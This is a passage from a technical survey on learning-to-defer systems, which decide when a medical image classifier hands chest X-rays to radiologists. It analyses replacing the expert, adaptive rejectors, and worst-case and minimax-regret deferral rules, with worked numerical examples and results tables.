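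Yu and colleagues show how much this matters in a related problem, whether radiologists who made larger errors without AI gained more from AI advice. They found a strong association, with a coefficient of 0.36, when they measured errors and gains on the same films, but the association was not statistically significant when they used separate films. Radiologists who happened to do badly on some films tended to look improved on them afterwards, whether or not they had really improved.

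Tailor and colleagues ran one of the first tests with held-out experts. They trained on ten experts, then replaced five of them with new ones and chose one expert at random for each test image. The score therefore combines results for familiar and new experts and doesn't show how well the system works with the expert it handles worst. Their adaptive system outperformed a fixed rejector for the average expert, but its lead shrank as they made the experts more alike, as the bound on regret would suggest.

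All ten experts came from the same artificial population, though. Strong, Saha and colleagues (2025) found in *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* that existing methods for new experts performed poorly with people unlike those in training, so a hospital that hires temporary staff should also test its system with radiologists from elsewhere. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* includes a test on photographs labelled by real people.

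Collab-CXR, a public dataset analysed in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), could be used for a test with real radiologists. In it, 227 radiologists judged 15 findings on chest X-rays of 324 patients. On average, about 26 radiologists read each patient's films without AI, and their mean accuracy was 90.1%, measured as agreement with a panel of five experts. Each person read only 30 to 60 patients' films without AI, which is little data for fitting a personal rejector, so the dataset is better suited to scoring a frozen rule with many different people.

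### A trained system meets an expert off the usual pattern

Mou and colleagues tested frozen systems with an expert who departs from the training pattern. Although the expert is the same person, the effect is similar to a replacement because the rejector relies on an accuracy that no longer holds.

They started from three CIFAR-10H annotators whose accuracy changed during a session. Annotator 454 was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply, annotator 1004 had a temporary collapse, and annotator 54 had a milder decline. Each simulated expert followed one annotator's accuracy curve over a sequence of 50 images. The researchers trained three systems for each expert:

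- A standard system ignores the position of an image in the sequence.
- A per-position system has a separate "defer" output for each of the 50 positions.
- A recurrent system has a network with a running memory, which also receives the result of the expert's latest deferred case.

The experiment lowered the expert's accuracy by 5, 10 or 15 points for five consecutive images, without retraining the systems. The table gives each time-aware system's lead over the standard system on those images, in points of team accuracy.

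| Annotator | Per-position, no dip | Per-position, 15-point dip | Recurrent, no dip | Recurrent, 15-point dip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 3.44 | 2.80 | 3.33 | 2.43 |
| 1004 | 2.01 | 1.38 | 2.15 | 0.74 |
| 54 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

The closer fit to the expert still improved team accuracy during the dip, but by less. When an expert's accuracy falls by the same amount on every image, a team with a frozen deferral rule loses that amount times its deferral rate. The per-position system's shrinking lead implies that its deferral rate was roughly five percentage points higher than the standard system's, so the dip lowered its accuracy more. The recurrent system could partly correct itself using feedback on deferred cases. For annotator 1004, that feedback added 0.03 points without a dip and 0.39 points during the deepest one.

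Another test continued the sequence for ten images beyond the 50 used in training and shifted the expert's final accuracy up or down by as much as 10 points. The recurrent system beat the standard one by at least 5.7 points with annotator 454, but with annotator 54 it was 1.58 points worse when the expert was 10 points less accurate than expected. The per-position system, which reused its last output, beat the standard one in all 15 combinations of annotator and shift.

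These figures are gains over another frozen system, so they don't measure how much accuracy either system lost. The three experts were also unusual, because they came from the 18 of 2,571 annotators who lost more than 10 points between the first and second halves of their session. The simulated accuracy depends only on an image's position, so the dip affects every kind of image equally. The test therefore can't show the damage in the running example, where the new expert is worse on exactly the films the system defers.

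### What simulated experts hide

Most published results on deferral, including nearly all those on a change of expert, use simulated experts. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that few large public datasets include answers from several experts, so most researchers add artificial errors to the true labels. Often the simulated expert is always right on some classes and guesses on the rest. Alves and colleagues call this too simple, because real experts' errors depend on how difficult a case is. Their own experiments use nine synthetic fraud analysts whose errors depend on many features of a transaction.

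Simple simulated experts can make replacement look far worse than it is. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and an expert is perfect on five of them and guesses on the others. A system defers 40% of the images, all from the expert's perfect classes. If the replacement is perfect on another five classes chosen at random, accuracy on the deferred images falls from 100% to 55% on average, which lowers team accuracy by 18 points. Among the real CIFAR-10H annotators, overall accuracy has a standard deviation of 5.28 points, so two people picked at random differ by at most 7.5 points on average. At the same deferral rate, a gap of that size would lower team accuracy by 3 points. The gap could be larger on the harder images that a system tends to defer, but probably not large enough to match the simulation.

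Simulating experts with randomly chosen strong classes inflates the benefits of tailoring, since it gives the rejector sharp boundaries to learn. It also leaves out shared difficulty. Real radiologists tend to struggle with the same faint or ambiguous films, which makes them more interchangeable than these simulated experts. Simulated experts with the same accuracy on every case understate the benefits of tailoring, because they have no individual strengths that a replacement might lack.

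Using real people's data doesn't always solve this. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* uses CIFAR-10H, but those labels cover only the test images, so it generated the experts' training answers from the pooled errors of all annotators, which removed the differences between individuals. Mou and colleagues trained their systems on simulated versions of three annotators but also tested them with the annotators' actual answers. The recurrent system gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points over the standard one, close to its gains in simulation, though with only 200 answers per person, the 0.8-point gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

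Their chest X-ray experiment shows that a simulation may have to depart far from reality to produce an effect. They took the pattern of a radiologist's working week from a study of fatigue and scaled it to the range of accuracies measured for real radiologists. The resulting changes were too small to alter the deferral decision over the week, so they amplified the swings until the simulated radiologist's accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. They describe the result as a stress test.

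## Rejectors that adapt to an expert they have not seen

A frozen rejector does damage because its decisions don't depend on who is on duty. When the hospital knows all its radiologists in advance and has their records, the simplest remedy is to train the rejector on all of those records.

### A known roster

A roster system, such as the one in Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick's *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022), has one "defer" output per expert and gives each film to the classifier or expert with the highest score. With both experts available in the example, it would leave type A to the classifier, send type B to Expert 1 and send type C to Expert 2. Team accuracy would be 93%, higher than for any team with only one of the experts.

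When a radiologist on the roster is away, the system can ignore its output for that person. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) trains with a set of available experts that changes from round to round, and its loss leaves out whoever is missing. But every expert who can appear belongs to a pool fixed at the start.

The model has no output for a newcomer. If the hospital reuses a departed colleague's output, it is back to the frozen system. Adding an output means retraining with the newcomer's answers on the training films. In one comparison on skin lesions, described below, roster methods used 8,000 answers per expert. Liu and colleagues found that the classifier also tends to get weaker as the roster grows.

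### Deferring to the average expert

If the newcomer comes from the same pool as earlier radiologists, the earlier records give a rough estimate of the newcomer's accuracy on each kind of film. For any fixed rejector, team accuracy averaged over the pool is given by the single-expert formula with α(x) replaced by ᾱ(x), which is again the pool's average accuracy on film x. The best fixed rejector therefore defers where ᾱ(x) ≥ κ(x).

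In the example, if the two experts are equally likely to be on duty, their average accuracy is 90% on type A films, 82.5% on type B and 75% on type C. The general classifier's accuracy is 95%, 80% and 70%, so the rule defers types B and C.

| Rejector, with the general classifier | Deferral rate | With Expert 1 | With Expert 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to Expert 1 and frozen | 20% | 90% | 85% | 87.5% |
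| Fitted to the average expert | 40% | 89% | 88% | 88.5% |
| Fitted to whoever is on duty | 20% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The average-expert rule is one point better than the frozen rule and 1.5 points worse than a perfect fit, and it takes twice as much of the radiologists' time. The shortfall comes entirely from types B and C, because on type A the classifier beats both experts and it makes no difference who is on duty. Information about the individual expert is useful only where some experts beat the classifier and others don't.

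Tailor and colleagues train such a rejector by changing one term of the 2020 loss. They replace 1{m = y}, which is either 0 or 1, with the share of experts who got the case right. If seven out of ten radiologists read a film correctly, the "defer" term has a weight of 0.7.

A fixed rule needs nothing from a new expert, but it fails when the experts in the pool vary widely in accuracy. In the two-dimensional simulation from the previous section, the experts were right 58.7% of the time on average, so the best fixed rule defers the whole cluster where the classifier does no better than chance. With the worst expert, accuracy in that cluster falls from 50% to 1%. An adaptive rejector that received 60 of the current expert's past decisions never deferred to the worst expert and deferred the entire cluster to the best one.

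### Learning from a context set

That adaptive rejector comes from the same 2024 paper, and the approach is called learning to defer to a population. Each expert e is a random draw from a population, and the rejector takes both the film and a description of the expert as input. The best rule defers when α_e(x), this expert's chance of being right on the film, is at least κ(x).

A description of the expert could list facts such as years of practice and certifications. Tailor and colleagues prefer a context set, a small sample of the expert's decisions on cases with known answers. They suggest that a radiologist could produce one by reading a few old films as a warm-up before a shift.

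Fine-tuning, one of two ways tested for using the context set, starts from the average-expert system. When a new expert arrives, 1 to 20 steps of gradient descent on the context set adjust the network's last layer. This layer also produces the classifier's scores, so a small, unrepresentative context set could make the classifier worse too.

The alternative is a set encoder, a network that takes the context set as input and needs no further training when the expert changes. It turns each context case (the film, the true answer and the expert's answer) into a list of 128 numbers and averages the lists. The rejector takes this average and the new film as inputs. Training covers many experts and uses a fresh context set each time, so the encoder learns how to use context sets in general. This approach is called meta-learning.

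A plain average weights every context case equally, but a radiologist who is poor overall may still be excellent on films like the one at hand. A further version therefore uses attention to give more weight to context cases that resemble the new film. To test it, the researchers merged CIFAR-100's classes into 20 broad categories. Each simulated expert was perfect on only three of the five classes within each of four categories, and the context set recorded only the broad categories. Attention outperformed the plain average, and outperformed fine-tuning by a wider margin, even though a context set of 100 images held only about one from each original class.

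The main experiments used CIFAR-10, traffic signs and photographs of skin lesions, with context sets of 50, 50 and 140 images respectively. Each simulated expert was perfect on one class, or on five for the traffic signs. On other classes, the expert was right with probability p and otherwise guessed. The set encoder outperformed the average-expert system because it sent experts the images they were good at. Fine-tuning gave a smaller improvement. When the researchers capped the number of deferrals, the set encoder kept its advantage on traffic signs and skin lesions only with the most varied experts.

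These experts were unusually easy to describe. With p at 0.1, an expert on CIFAR-10 is right on every image of its strong class and on 19% of the others. A context set of 50 has about five images per class, and an expert has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of getting all five right on a given weak class. Real people whose accuracy differs by a few percentage points on each class would look much the same in such a small sample.

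The test also makes fine-tuning appear slower than it would be in practice. Fine-tuning took 248 seconds to process 5,000 images, compared with 15 seconds for the set encoder, but the test drew a new expert every eight images. That is about 0.4 seconds per expert, which is trivial for a hospital that changes radiologists a few times a day.

Tailor and colleagues also tested the set encoder on experts without a context set, using a row of zeros in its place. The system kept nearly 99% of the CIFAR-10 images, which they consider safe because it knows nothing about the expert. But its training always included context sets, so the same behaviour isn't guaranteed elsewhere. Their appendix also gives p as 0.95 for this test. If that figure is correct, the system rarely deferred to experts who were right about 96% of the time, which is safe only if the classifier is nearly as good. Fine-tuning has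 a fallback, because without a context set it leaves the average-expert system unchanged. The paper suggests that set-encoder users also train an average-expert system as a fallback.

### Estimating accuracy directly

A set encoder's summary of an expert is a list of numbers with no clear meaning, so a hospital can't check it. In *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer*, Strong and colleagues replaced it with an explicit estimate of the expert's accuracy and its uncertainty.

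The standard tool for this is the Beta-Binomial model. Before seeing any answers, the designer describes the expert's accuracy on some kind of case with a Beta(a, b) distribution, which acts like a previous record of a right answers and b wrong ones. If the expert then gets t out of n cases right, the distribution becomes Beta(a + t, b + n − t), with

mean μ = (a + t) / (a + b + n) and standard deviation σ = √( μ(1 − μ) / (a + b + n + 1) )

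A newcomer reads 20 type B films and gets 14 right. If we start from a = b = 1, which treats every accuracy as equally likely, the newcomer's estimated accuracy has a mean of 15/22, or 0.68, and a standard deviation of about 0.10. The general classifier is right on 80% of these films, so the system should keep them. Under this estimate, there is still an 11% chance that the newcomer is better than the classifier.

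The starting values can also carry prior knowledge. With a = 8.25 and b = 1.75, the system assumes that the newcomer matches the average expert's 82.5% on type B and gives that assumption the weight of ten films. Without a context set, the system defers type B, as the average-expert rule does. With a context set in which the newcomer read 14 of 20 type B films correctly, the estimate falls to 0.74 and the system keeps type B films. But if the newcomer is unlike earlier radiologists, the prior pulls the estimate in the wrong direction until enough readings outweigh it.

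### How large a context set has to be

In the running example, the newcomer reads 20 films of each type, 60 in all, and the system defers a type whenever the newcomer's estimated mean accuracy on it is at least the classifier's accuracy. With estimates that start from a = b = 1, the team scores 89.3% on average over the two experts. This recovers about half of the 1.5-point gap between the average-expert rule and a perfect fit.

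The system commonly makes a mistake on type A films. A radiologist who is right on 90% of these films has a 12% chance of reading all 20 correctly. When that happens, the estimate is just above the classifier's 95%, so the system defers all type A films and loses three points of accuracy. The designer can prevent this by deferring only when the mean minus one standard deviation reaches the classifier's accuracy. But the system then misses more of the newcomer's real strengths, and average accuracy falls to about 89.0%.

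On the film types that matter most, the two experts' accuracy differs from each other's or from the classifier's by 15 to 25 points. Detecting smaller gaps takes far more readings. The hospital needs about 200 readings of one type of film to distinguish a radiologist who is right 85% of the time from a classifier that is right 80% of the time, with a standard error of half the gap.

A random sample of films is also a poor context set when disease is rare. In the Indian screening data, 0.3% of films were abnormal, so 50 random films would have a 14% chance of including an abnormal one. The hospital has to choose the films by type.

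### Experts unlike those in training

A context set describes the new expert, but how the rejector uses this information depends on which experts it was trained on. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*, a 2026 paper by the same group as *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer*, attributes failures with unfamiliar experts to how earlier rejectors store information about classes.

In those systems, each class has a fixed position in the rejector's input. For example, a rejector might receive an expert's estimated accuracy on types A, B and C as three numbers, always in that order. If it trains only with radiologists who are strong on B, it can learn to defer type B films when the second number is high. But it has never seen a high third number, so its behaviour is unpredictable when a type C specialist arrives. It has not learned the general rule that films should go to whoever is better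 at them.

The general rule doesn't depend on names. If someone relabelled every B as C and every C as B, in the films, the classifier and the expert's record alike, the right decision on each film would be the same. Identity-free deferral makes the rejector obey this symmetry by removing the positions. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* computes a Beta-Binomial estimate for each class and then gives the rejector only six numbers:

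- the classifier's confidence in its top answer, and in the class where the expert seems strongest
- the mean and variance of the expert's estimated accuracy on the classifier's top answer
- the mean and variance of the expert's estimated accuracy on the expert's strongest class

A type C specialist now looks the same to the rejector as a type B specialist did in training.

Training needs no expert answers beyond the context sets. Where the 2020 loss checks whether the expert got a training case right, this one uses the estimate:

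loss = −log p_y − 1{y is the expert's strongest class} · max(0, μ − aσ) · log p_⊥

Here μ and σ are the estimated mean and standard deviation of the expert's accuracy on class y, and a is a constant that sets how cautious the system is. In a blood cell experiment, each expert supplied 120 answers, while the earlier method needed each expert's answers on all 11,959 training images.

The table gives team accuracy in percent, averaged over all limits on the deferral rate. The medical image figures are for simulated experts whose skill varies sharply between classes. The photograph figures are for real annotators and come from Wizwand's benchmark listing *Learning to Defer on ImageNet 16H OOD*.

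| Task | Experts' strengths | Identity-free deferral | Set encoder, plain average | Set encoder, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | As in training | 80 | 78 | 78 |
| Skin lesions | Unlike training | 77 | 73 | 73 |
| Blood cells | As in training | 81 | 77 | 78 |
| Blood cells | Unlike training | 80 | 74 | 74 |
| Photographs, noise level 95 | Unlike training | 76 | 74 | 73 |
| Photographs, noise level 110 | Unlike training | 71 | 68 | 67 |
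| Photographs, noise level 125 | Unlike training | 66 | 63 | 61 |

Every method was less accurate with unfamiliar experts, but on the medical images identity-free deferral lost one to three points while the set encoders lost three to five. With real annotators, it was two or three points more accurate than the better set encoder. Attention helped with experts from the training population but was slightly worse than a plain average here. All the methods did about equally well with simulated experts whose skills were more even.

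The method estimates an expert's accuracy separately for each true class, so it can't represent an expert who reads some films of a class much better than others. In a system that only reports "normal" or "abnormal", the profile consists of the expert's sensitivity and specificity, so the method couldn't distinguish Expert 1's strength on type B from Expert 2's on type C unless the classifier named the finding.

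The loss also rewards deferral only on the expert's strongest class. Even if each type were its own class, Expert 2's strongest would be type A, at 90%, where the classifier is even more accurate. The loss would not train the system to defer to Expert 2 on type C, the only type where this expert helps, so the team's accuracy would probably stay at the classifier's 87%.

The guarantee for finding the strongest class also needs more readings than most newcomers could supply. With K classes and a gap of Δ between the expert's best class and the next, it requires

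n ≥ ½ · ln(2K/δ) · (2/Δ)²

context cases per class to be right with probability 1 − δ. For three types, a gap of 20 points and 95% certainty, n is about 240. Smaller sets will often work, since the formula covers the worst case.

### Matching experts to doubtful answers without training

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* replaces the trained rejector with conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's scores into a set of plausible answers. In the simplest version, the set contains every answer whose softmax probability is above a cutoff. The designer sets the cutoff so that, for example, 95% of the true answers on held-out cases are above it. For new cases of the same kind, the set then contains the true answer at least 95% of the time. The system reports the answer if the set has only one and defers if it has several.

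To choose an expert, the system then computes each expert's accuracy on past cases where both the true answer and the expert's answer were in the current set. The paper calls this accuracy segregativity. If the classifier can't decide between "cat" and "dog", the image goes to the expert who is best at telling cats from dogs, regardless of how well that person identifies ships. The calculation ignores cases where the expert gave an answer outside the set, so often mistaking cats for frogs doesn't lower an expert's score.

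A new expert can join by labelling a sample with equal numbers of images from each class. In the experiments, this sample was 800 images for CIFAR-10 and 140 for skin lesions. Another 700 expert-labelled images helped to choose the cutoff in each case. The totals were 1,500 and 840 images per expert, compared with 50,000 and 8,000 for the roster methods.

The table compares the method with the most accurate roster method for each task and classifier.

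| Task and classifier | Accuracy, segregativity | Accuracy, best roster method | Deferral rate, segregativity | Deferral rate, best roster method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 99.2% | 99.6% | 49% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 99.3% | 99.6% | 64% | 100% |
| Skin lesions, ResNet-18 | 89.6% | 89.2% | 39% | 15% |
| Skin lesions, VGG-11 | 90.0% | 90.2% | 37% | 12% |
| Skin lesions, DenseNet-161 | 90.8% | 90.2% | 32% | 7% |

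Accuracy was about equal, but on skin lesions segregativity used 2.5 to 5 times as much expert time, partly because the roster method trained its classifier for longer.

The paper reports that segregativity needs up to 91.3% fewer expert labels. This figure compares the 1,500 labels it used on CIFAR-10 with the 17,196 that a roster method would need to beat it reliably. But that roster method trained its classifier from scratch, while segregativity started with a trained one. A roster method that also started with a trained classifier would need 11,407 labels, which makes the reduction about 87%. Both roster label counts are the low end of an estimated range, so the real reductions may be larger.

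The experiments compared methods on a fixed group of experts, so they show how much data a new expert would have to supply but not how well the system works after an expert is replaced. The method adapts only when it has several experts to choose from. With one radiologist on duty, the decision to defer depends on the classifier alone, as in confidence-based rejection. If the only possible answers are "normal" and "abnormal", every doubtful film has the same set of possible answers, so segregativity equals overall accuracy. In the example, Expert 1 would get every deferred film, including the type C films that Expert 2 reads 20 points better, because Expert 1's overall accuracy is 86% and Expert 2's is 85%.

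### Correcting the estimate on the job

A context set describes the expert at one moment. Once a new expert starts work, each deferred case that gets a confirmed diagnosis adds to the record. The recurrent rejector from Mou and colleagues uses this kind of feedback. While the system handles cases itself, the rejector reuses the expert's result from the last deferred case. During training it received the expert's result on every image, which a hospital would not have.

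Feedback from deferred cases can correct an overestimate of an expert's accuracy, but not an underestimate that stops the system from deferring. Suppose that Expert 2 reads the 20 type C films in the context set so unusually badly that the estimate falls below the classifier's 70%, which has a 7% chance of happening. The system then keeps every type C film, never gets another reading from Expert 2 on that type, and loses three points for as long as Expert 2 stays. If the context set instead makes Expert 2 look too good on type B, the system defers those films, and the poor readings soon bring the estimate down. The random audit readings proposed by Nash and colleagues would correct both kinds of mistake.

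## Rules built for the worst-case expert

Adapting a deferral rule to a new expert requires examples of that expert's decisions, and a hospital may have none when a temporary radiologist arrives for a night shift. The designer can then choose one fixed rule that does tolerably well with any expert who might plausibly arrive. These possible experts form the uncertainty set, U. Each is represented by a function α(x), the expert's chance of being right about film x.

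### Worst-case accuracy and regret

The classifier stays fixed, with a known chance κ(x) of being right on film x, but the rejector can now randomise. Its output r(x) is the probability of deferring film x, which can be any number from 0 to 1. The earlier formula still gives T(r, α), the team accuracy of rule r with expert α.

The rule's worst-case accuracy is the lowest value of T over all the experts in U. A designer who wants the best guarantee solves

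max over r of [ min over α in U of T(r, α) ]

This is a minimax problem, because in terms of loss the designer minimises a maximum.

Regret gives a different target. With T*(α) for the team accuracy of the best rule for expert α, the minimax-regret rule solves

min over r of [ max over α in U of ( T*(α) − T(r, α) ) ]

*Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) applies the minimax-regret criterion to drug doses and argues for it on the ground that maximum regret measures how much ignorance of the true situation worsens a decision. A deferral rule with a small maximum regret performs nearly as well as the best rule for whichever expert arrives.

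### When only a range is known

Suppose the classifier is right with probability c on one kind of film, and the hospital knows only that the expert's accuracy α on such films lies between l and u, perhaps from a context set or from earlier radiologists' records. Suppose also that U allows any combination of accuracies within the ranges for different kinds of film, so the designer can treat each kind separately.

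If the system defers these films with probability r, the team is right with probability c + r(α − c). The least favourable expert has α = l, so the guaranteed accuracy is c + r(l − c), which is highest at r = 0 when l is below c and at r = 1 when l is above c. The worst-case rule therefore defers only if the least accurate expert in the range still beats the classifier, whatever the upper limit u.

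For regret, the choice is also clear if the whole range lies on one side of c. If c falls between l and u, the rule can go wrong in two ways. The expert may be better than the classifier, and then each film the system keeps costs up to u − c. Or the expert may be worse, and then each deferred film costs up to c − l. The largest possible regret is the greater of

(1 − r)(u − c) and r(c − l)

The first quantity falls as r rises and the second grows, so the maximum is smallest where they are equal:

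r = (u − c) / (u − l)

The regret at that point is (u − c)(c − l) / (u − l).

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives the general version, in which the accuracy of both options is uncertain. If the classifier's accuracy lies between l_c and u_c, the fraction to defer is

(u − l_c) / [ (u − l_c) + (u_c − l) ]

provided the ranges overlap. Suppose that a new scanner makes the classifier's accuracy on some films uncertain, between 55% and 80%, while the expert's lies between 65% and 85%. The minimax-regret rule defers two thirds of them. The worst-case rule defers all of them, because it compares the two lower limits and the expert's is higher.

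Manski calls this kind of problem partial identification, meaning that the data narrow a quantity to a range and more data of the same sort would never narrow it to a point. A hospital could collect a million more readings from Expert 1 without learning how a new expert reads type B.

These rules also give a reason for deferring on confidence alone. Suppose the hospital knows only that its radiologists are right on between 80% and 95% of every kind of film. The worst-case rule defers whenever the classifier's confidence is below 80%, which is Chow's rule with the lower bound l in place of the expert's accuracy. The minimax-regret rule defers every film below 80% and none above 95%. In between, it defers a fraction that falls steadily as confidence rises, such as two thirds of the films at 85% confidence.

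### How the uncertainty set decides the answer

In the running example, the general classifier is more accurate than both experts on type A. On type B, it is right on 80% of films, while the experts are right on 70% to 95%. On type C, it is right on 70%, while the experts are right on 65% to 85%.

When each case type has its own range of expert accuracy, the worst-case rule never defers, because the bottom of each range is below the classifier's accuracy on that type. The team therefore scores 87% with any expert. The minimax-regret rule defers (95 − 80)/(95 − 70) = 60% of type B cases and (85 − 70)/(85 − 65) = 75% of type C cases.

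The separate ranges, however, admit an expert who doesn't exist, with Expert 2's weakness on type B and Expert 1's weakness on type C. If the hospital knows that the person on duty will be one of the two actual experts, it can use a set with just those two members. Write r_B and r_C for the fractions of types B and C that the system defers. Team accuracy, in percentage points, is

- 87 + 3r_B − r_C with Expert 1
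- 87 − 2r_B + 3r_C with Expert 2

Deferring all of type C gives the team a score of 86 + 3r_B percent with one expert and 90 − 2r_B percent with the other. The two scores are equal, at 88.4%, when r_B is 0.8.

No rule can guarantee more than 88.4% with both experts. Suppose Expert 1 works 40% of the shifts and Expert 2 the other 60%. Their average accuracy is 80% on type B, the same as the classifier's, and 77% on type C, seven points above the classifier's. The best rule for this mixture averages 87 + 0.2 × 7 = 88.4%. A rule that scored above 88.4% with each expert would also average above 88.4% on the mixture, which is impossible. The worst-case rule is therefore an average-expert rule, fitted to the mixture of experts with the lowest achievable accuracy instead of the actual mixture. This holds whenever the set of experts is finite and the rule may randomise.

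The table compares the results, along with the average-expert rule from the previous section.

| Rule and uncertainty set | Type B deferred | Type C deferred | Deferral rate | With Expert 1 | With Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case accuracy, separate ranges | 0% | 0% | 0% | 87% | 87% |
| Minimax regret, separate ranges | 60% | 75% | 27% | 88.05% | 88.05% |
| Worst-case accuracy, the two experts | 80% | 100% | 36% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
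| The same, deferring at most 20% of films | 44% | 56% | 20% | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| Average-expert rule | 100% | 100% | 40% | 89% | 88% |

Minimising regret over the two experts gives the same rules as maximising worst-case accuracy, because the best team for each expert scores 90%, with or without the cap. The rule for two experts raises the lower of the two scores to 88.4%, from 88% under the average-expert rule. If the experts share the shifts equally, it lowers average accuracy by 0.1 points.

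The cap has a larger effect. If the hospital can defer only a fifth of the films, it could defer all of type B (90% with Expert 1, 85% with Expert 2) or all of type C (86% and 90%). Splitting the expert's time almost evenly between the two types guarantees 87.8%, less than a point above the classifier alone.

The guarantee of 88.4% covers only the two experts in the set. With a new expert who is right on 70% of type B films and 65% of type C, the same rule scores 84.4%, 2.6 points worse than the classifier alone. The minimax-regret rule for separate ranges allows for such an expert but still scores only 85.05% with them, because it weighs missed gains as heavily as losses. Only the rule that never defers does at least as well as the classifier alone with every expert in the wider set, because it always uses the classifier's answer.

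Poor estimates widen the set too, because the lowest of many measured scores tends to fall below the lowest true accuracy. If 20 radiologists each have a true accuracy of 82% on type B films, a hospital that set l to the lowest measured score could easily put it below the classifier's 80% and stop deferring type B films.

### Deferring at random

*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) reports a proof that with two options, and real doubt about which is better, the minimax-regret choice always randomises. If a hospital could lose at most M_k by keeping every film of one type and at most M_d by deferring every one, randomising limits the loss to M_k · M_d / (M_k + M_d), while a fixed choice limits it only to the smaller of M_k and M_d. For type B, M_k is 15 points and M_d is 10, so sending a randomly chosen 60% of the films to a radiologist limits the loss to 6 points, compared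 with 10 for a fixed choice.

Laws or norms that require equal treatment of equals can rule out randomising, as *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes for medical treatment. Two patients with the same kind of film might reasonably object if a random number decided which of them saw a doctor. Without randomising, the minimax-regret rule rounds its fraction for each type, deferring all cases of that type if the fraction is at least one half and none otherwise. In the example, it defers all of types B and C, as the average-expert rule does, and the maximum regret over the separate ranges rises from 1.95 points to 3.

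Randomising also gives the hospital a newcomer's readings on every doubtful type of film, much as random audits would, which it can use to narrow the range.

### Distributionally robust optimisation

A designer can't write down a range by hand for each of thousands of kinds of case. Distributionally robust optimisation instead uses a set of probability distributions built from data, usually every distribution within some distance of an estimated one. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) defines the method as picking the decision with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution in the set.

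Distributionally robust optimisation should suit cases where the expert is replaced, since Tailor and colleagues describe a complete change of the expert's identity as an extreme form of distribution shift. Yet as of December 2026, no published paper appears to apply it to a change of expert. Tailor and colleagues instead adapt to the new expert. Mou and colleagues try to track the expert's reliability, as does the related work they cite, such as a method that models accuracy as a function of accumulated workload. None of these methods is designed to guard against the worst expert.

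The closest general method comes from Wang, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*. They study a decision-maker who picks an action for each case and receives a reward Y that depends on the action. The mix of cases X stays the same, but the reward for a given case and action may change after training. They define the robust value of a policy π as

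V(π) = E_X [ min over Q of E_Q[ Y(π(X)) | X ] ]

where Q runs over the reward distributions within a KL divergence of δ from the one in the training data. The minimum is inside the average over cases, so the worst case can differ from one case to the next, as with separate ranges.

Deferral fits this framework with two actions, keep and defer, and a reward of 1 for a right answer. Wang and colleagues let the rewards of every action shift. A version for replacement should leave the classifier's part alone, since a new radiologist doesn't change the classifier's answers. For deferred films, suppose that the old expert was right with probability α. The set then contains every newcomer whose chance q of being right satisfies

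q · log(q/α) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − α)) ≤ δ

The smallest such q plays the part of l, and the system defers if it is at least κ(x).

Suppose the set is built around Expert 1's record on type B, where α is 95%. With δ = 0.10, the lowest accuracy in the set is about 83%, which still beats the classifier's 80%, so the system defers type B. At δ = 0.14 the lowest accuracy falls to 80%, and with any larger δ the system keeps every film. Expert 2's 70% enters the set only at δ = 0.32. The robust rule therefore either matches the frozen tailored rule, and is just as exposed to Expert 2, or never defers. Setting δ is also awkward because one value has to serve for all films, and at 0.32 the set includes people who are right on only 26% of type C.

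The KL divergence also causes trouble if the old expert never made a mistake on some kind of film. Any newcomer who does make mistakes on it is then infinitely far from the old expert, so no finite δ covers that newcomer. The method would treat the newcomer as perfect on those films too. Wang and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption, but short records without errors are common in practice.

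Chen and colleagues work with a set that avoids this. It assumes that a share ε of outcomes may be arbitrary while the rest follow the estimated distribution, which makes the worst-case expected loss

(1 − ε) · (average loss) + ε · (largest possible loss)

Much of their paper deals with losses with no upper limit, for which this sum can be infinite. In deferral the loss from a mistake is at most 1, so the sum is always finite. If a newcomer's answer is unreliable on a share ε of films of each kind, the lowest possible accuracy is (1 − ε)α(x). With Expert 1's record as the starting point, the system would defer type B films until ε passed about 16%.

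Either way, the designer has to hold the mix of cases fixed. Wang and colleagues explain, in general terms, that a decision-maker can see a change in the mix from the new cases and correct for it. The decision-maker can't see beforehand a change in how outcomes depend on the cases, so worst-case reasoning should be applied to that change. Letting both shift together makes the allowance δ cover changes that can't occur, so the estimate is too pessimistic.

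For team accuracy, the robust rule is the same as the ordinary one. The loss on each case is either 0 or 1. If the whole joint distribution of films, diagnoses and answers may shift by up to δ, the worst-case loss depends only on the rule's ordinary error rate and rises with it. The same is true if a share ε of the joint distribution may be replaced arbitrarily. The rule with the lowest ordinary loss then also has the lowest worst-case loss, so the hospital would get back the rejector tailored to Expert 1 even though it had optimized for robustness.

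Wang and colleagues also show how to learn such a rule from data. Searching over all distributions near the estimated one would be impossible, but the problem has an equivalent form with only two unknown numbers per case, which a model can estimate. The learned policy's shortfall against the best robust policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of past cases, and they prove that no method can improve on that rate. The method clearly outperformed earlier ones in their numerical studies. It requires that every action had some minimum chance of being taken on every kind of case. The log of a running deferral system doesn't meet this condition, so here too the hospital would need Expert 1's readings on a random sample of the films the system kept.

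### Robustness that relies on the same expert

Several published deferral methods use uncertainty sets, but the sets describe uncertainty in the software's estimates. These methods address choices such as which treatment to give, where the records show only what happened after the treatment the doctor chose. If the doctor acted on something the records omit, such as how frail a patient looked, a model trained on those records may attribute an effect of frailty to the treatment. Statisticians call the missing factor a hidden confounder.

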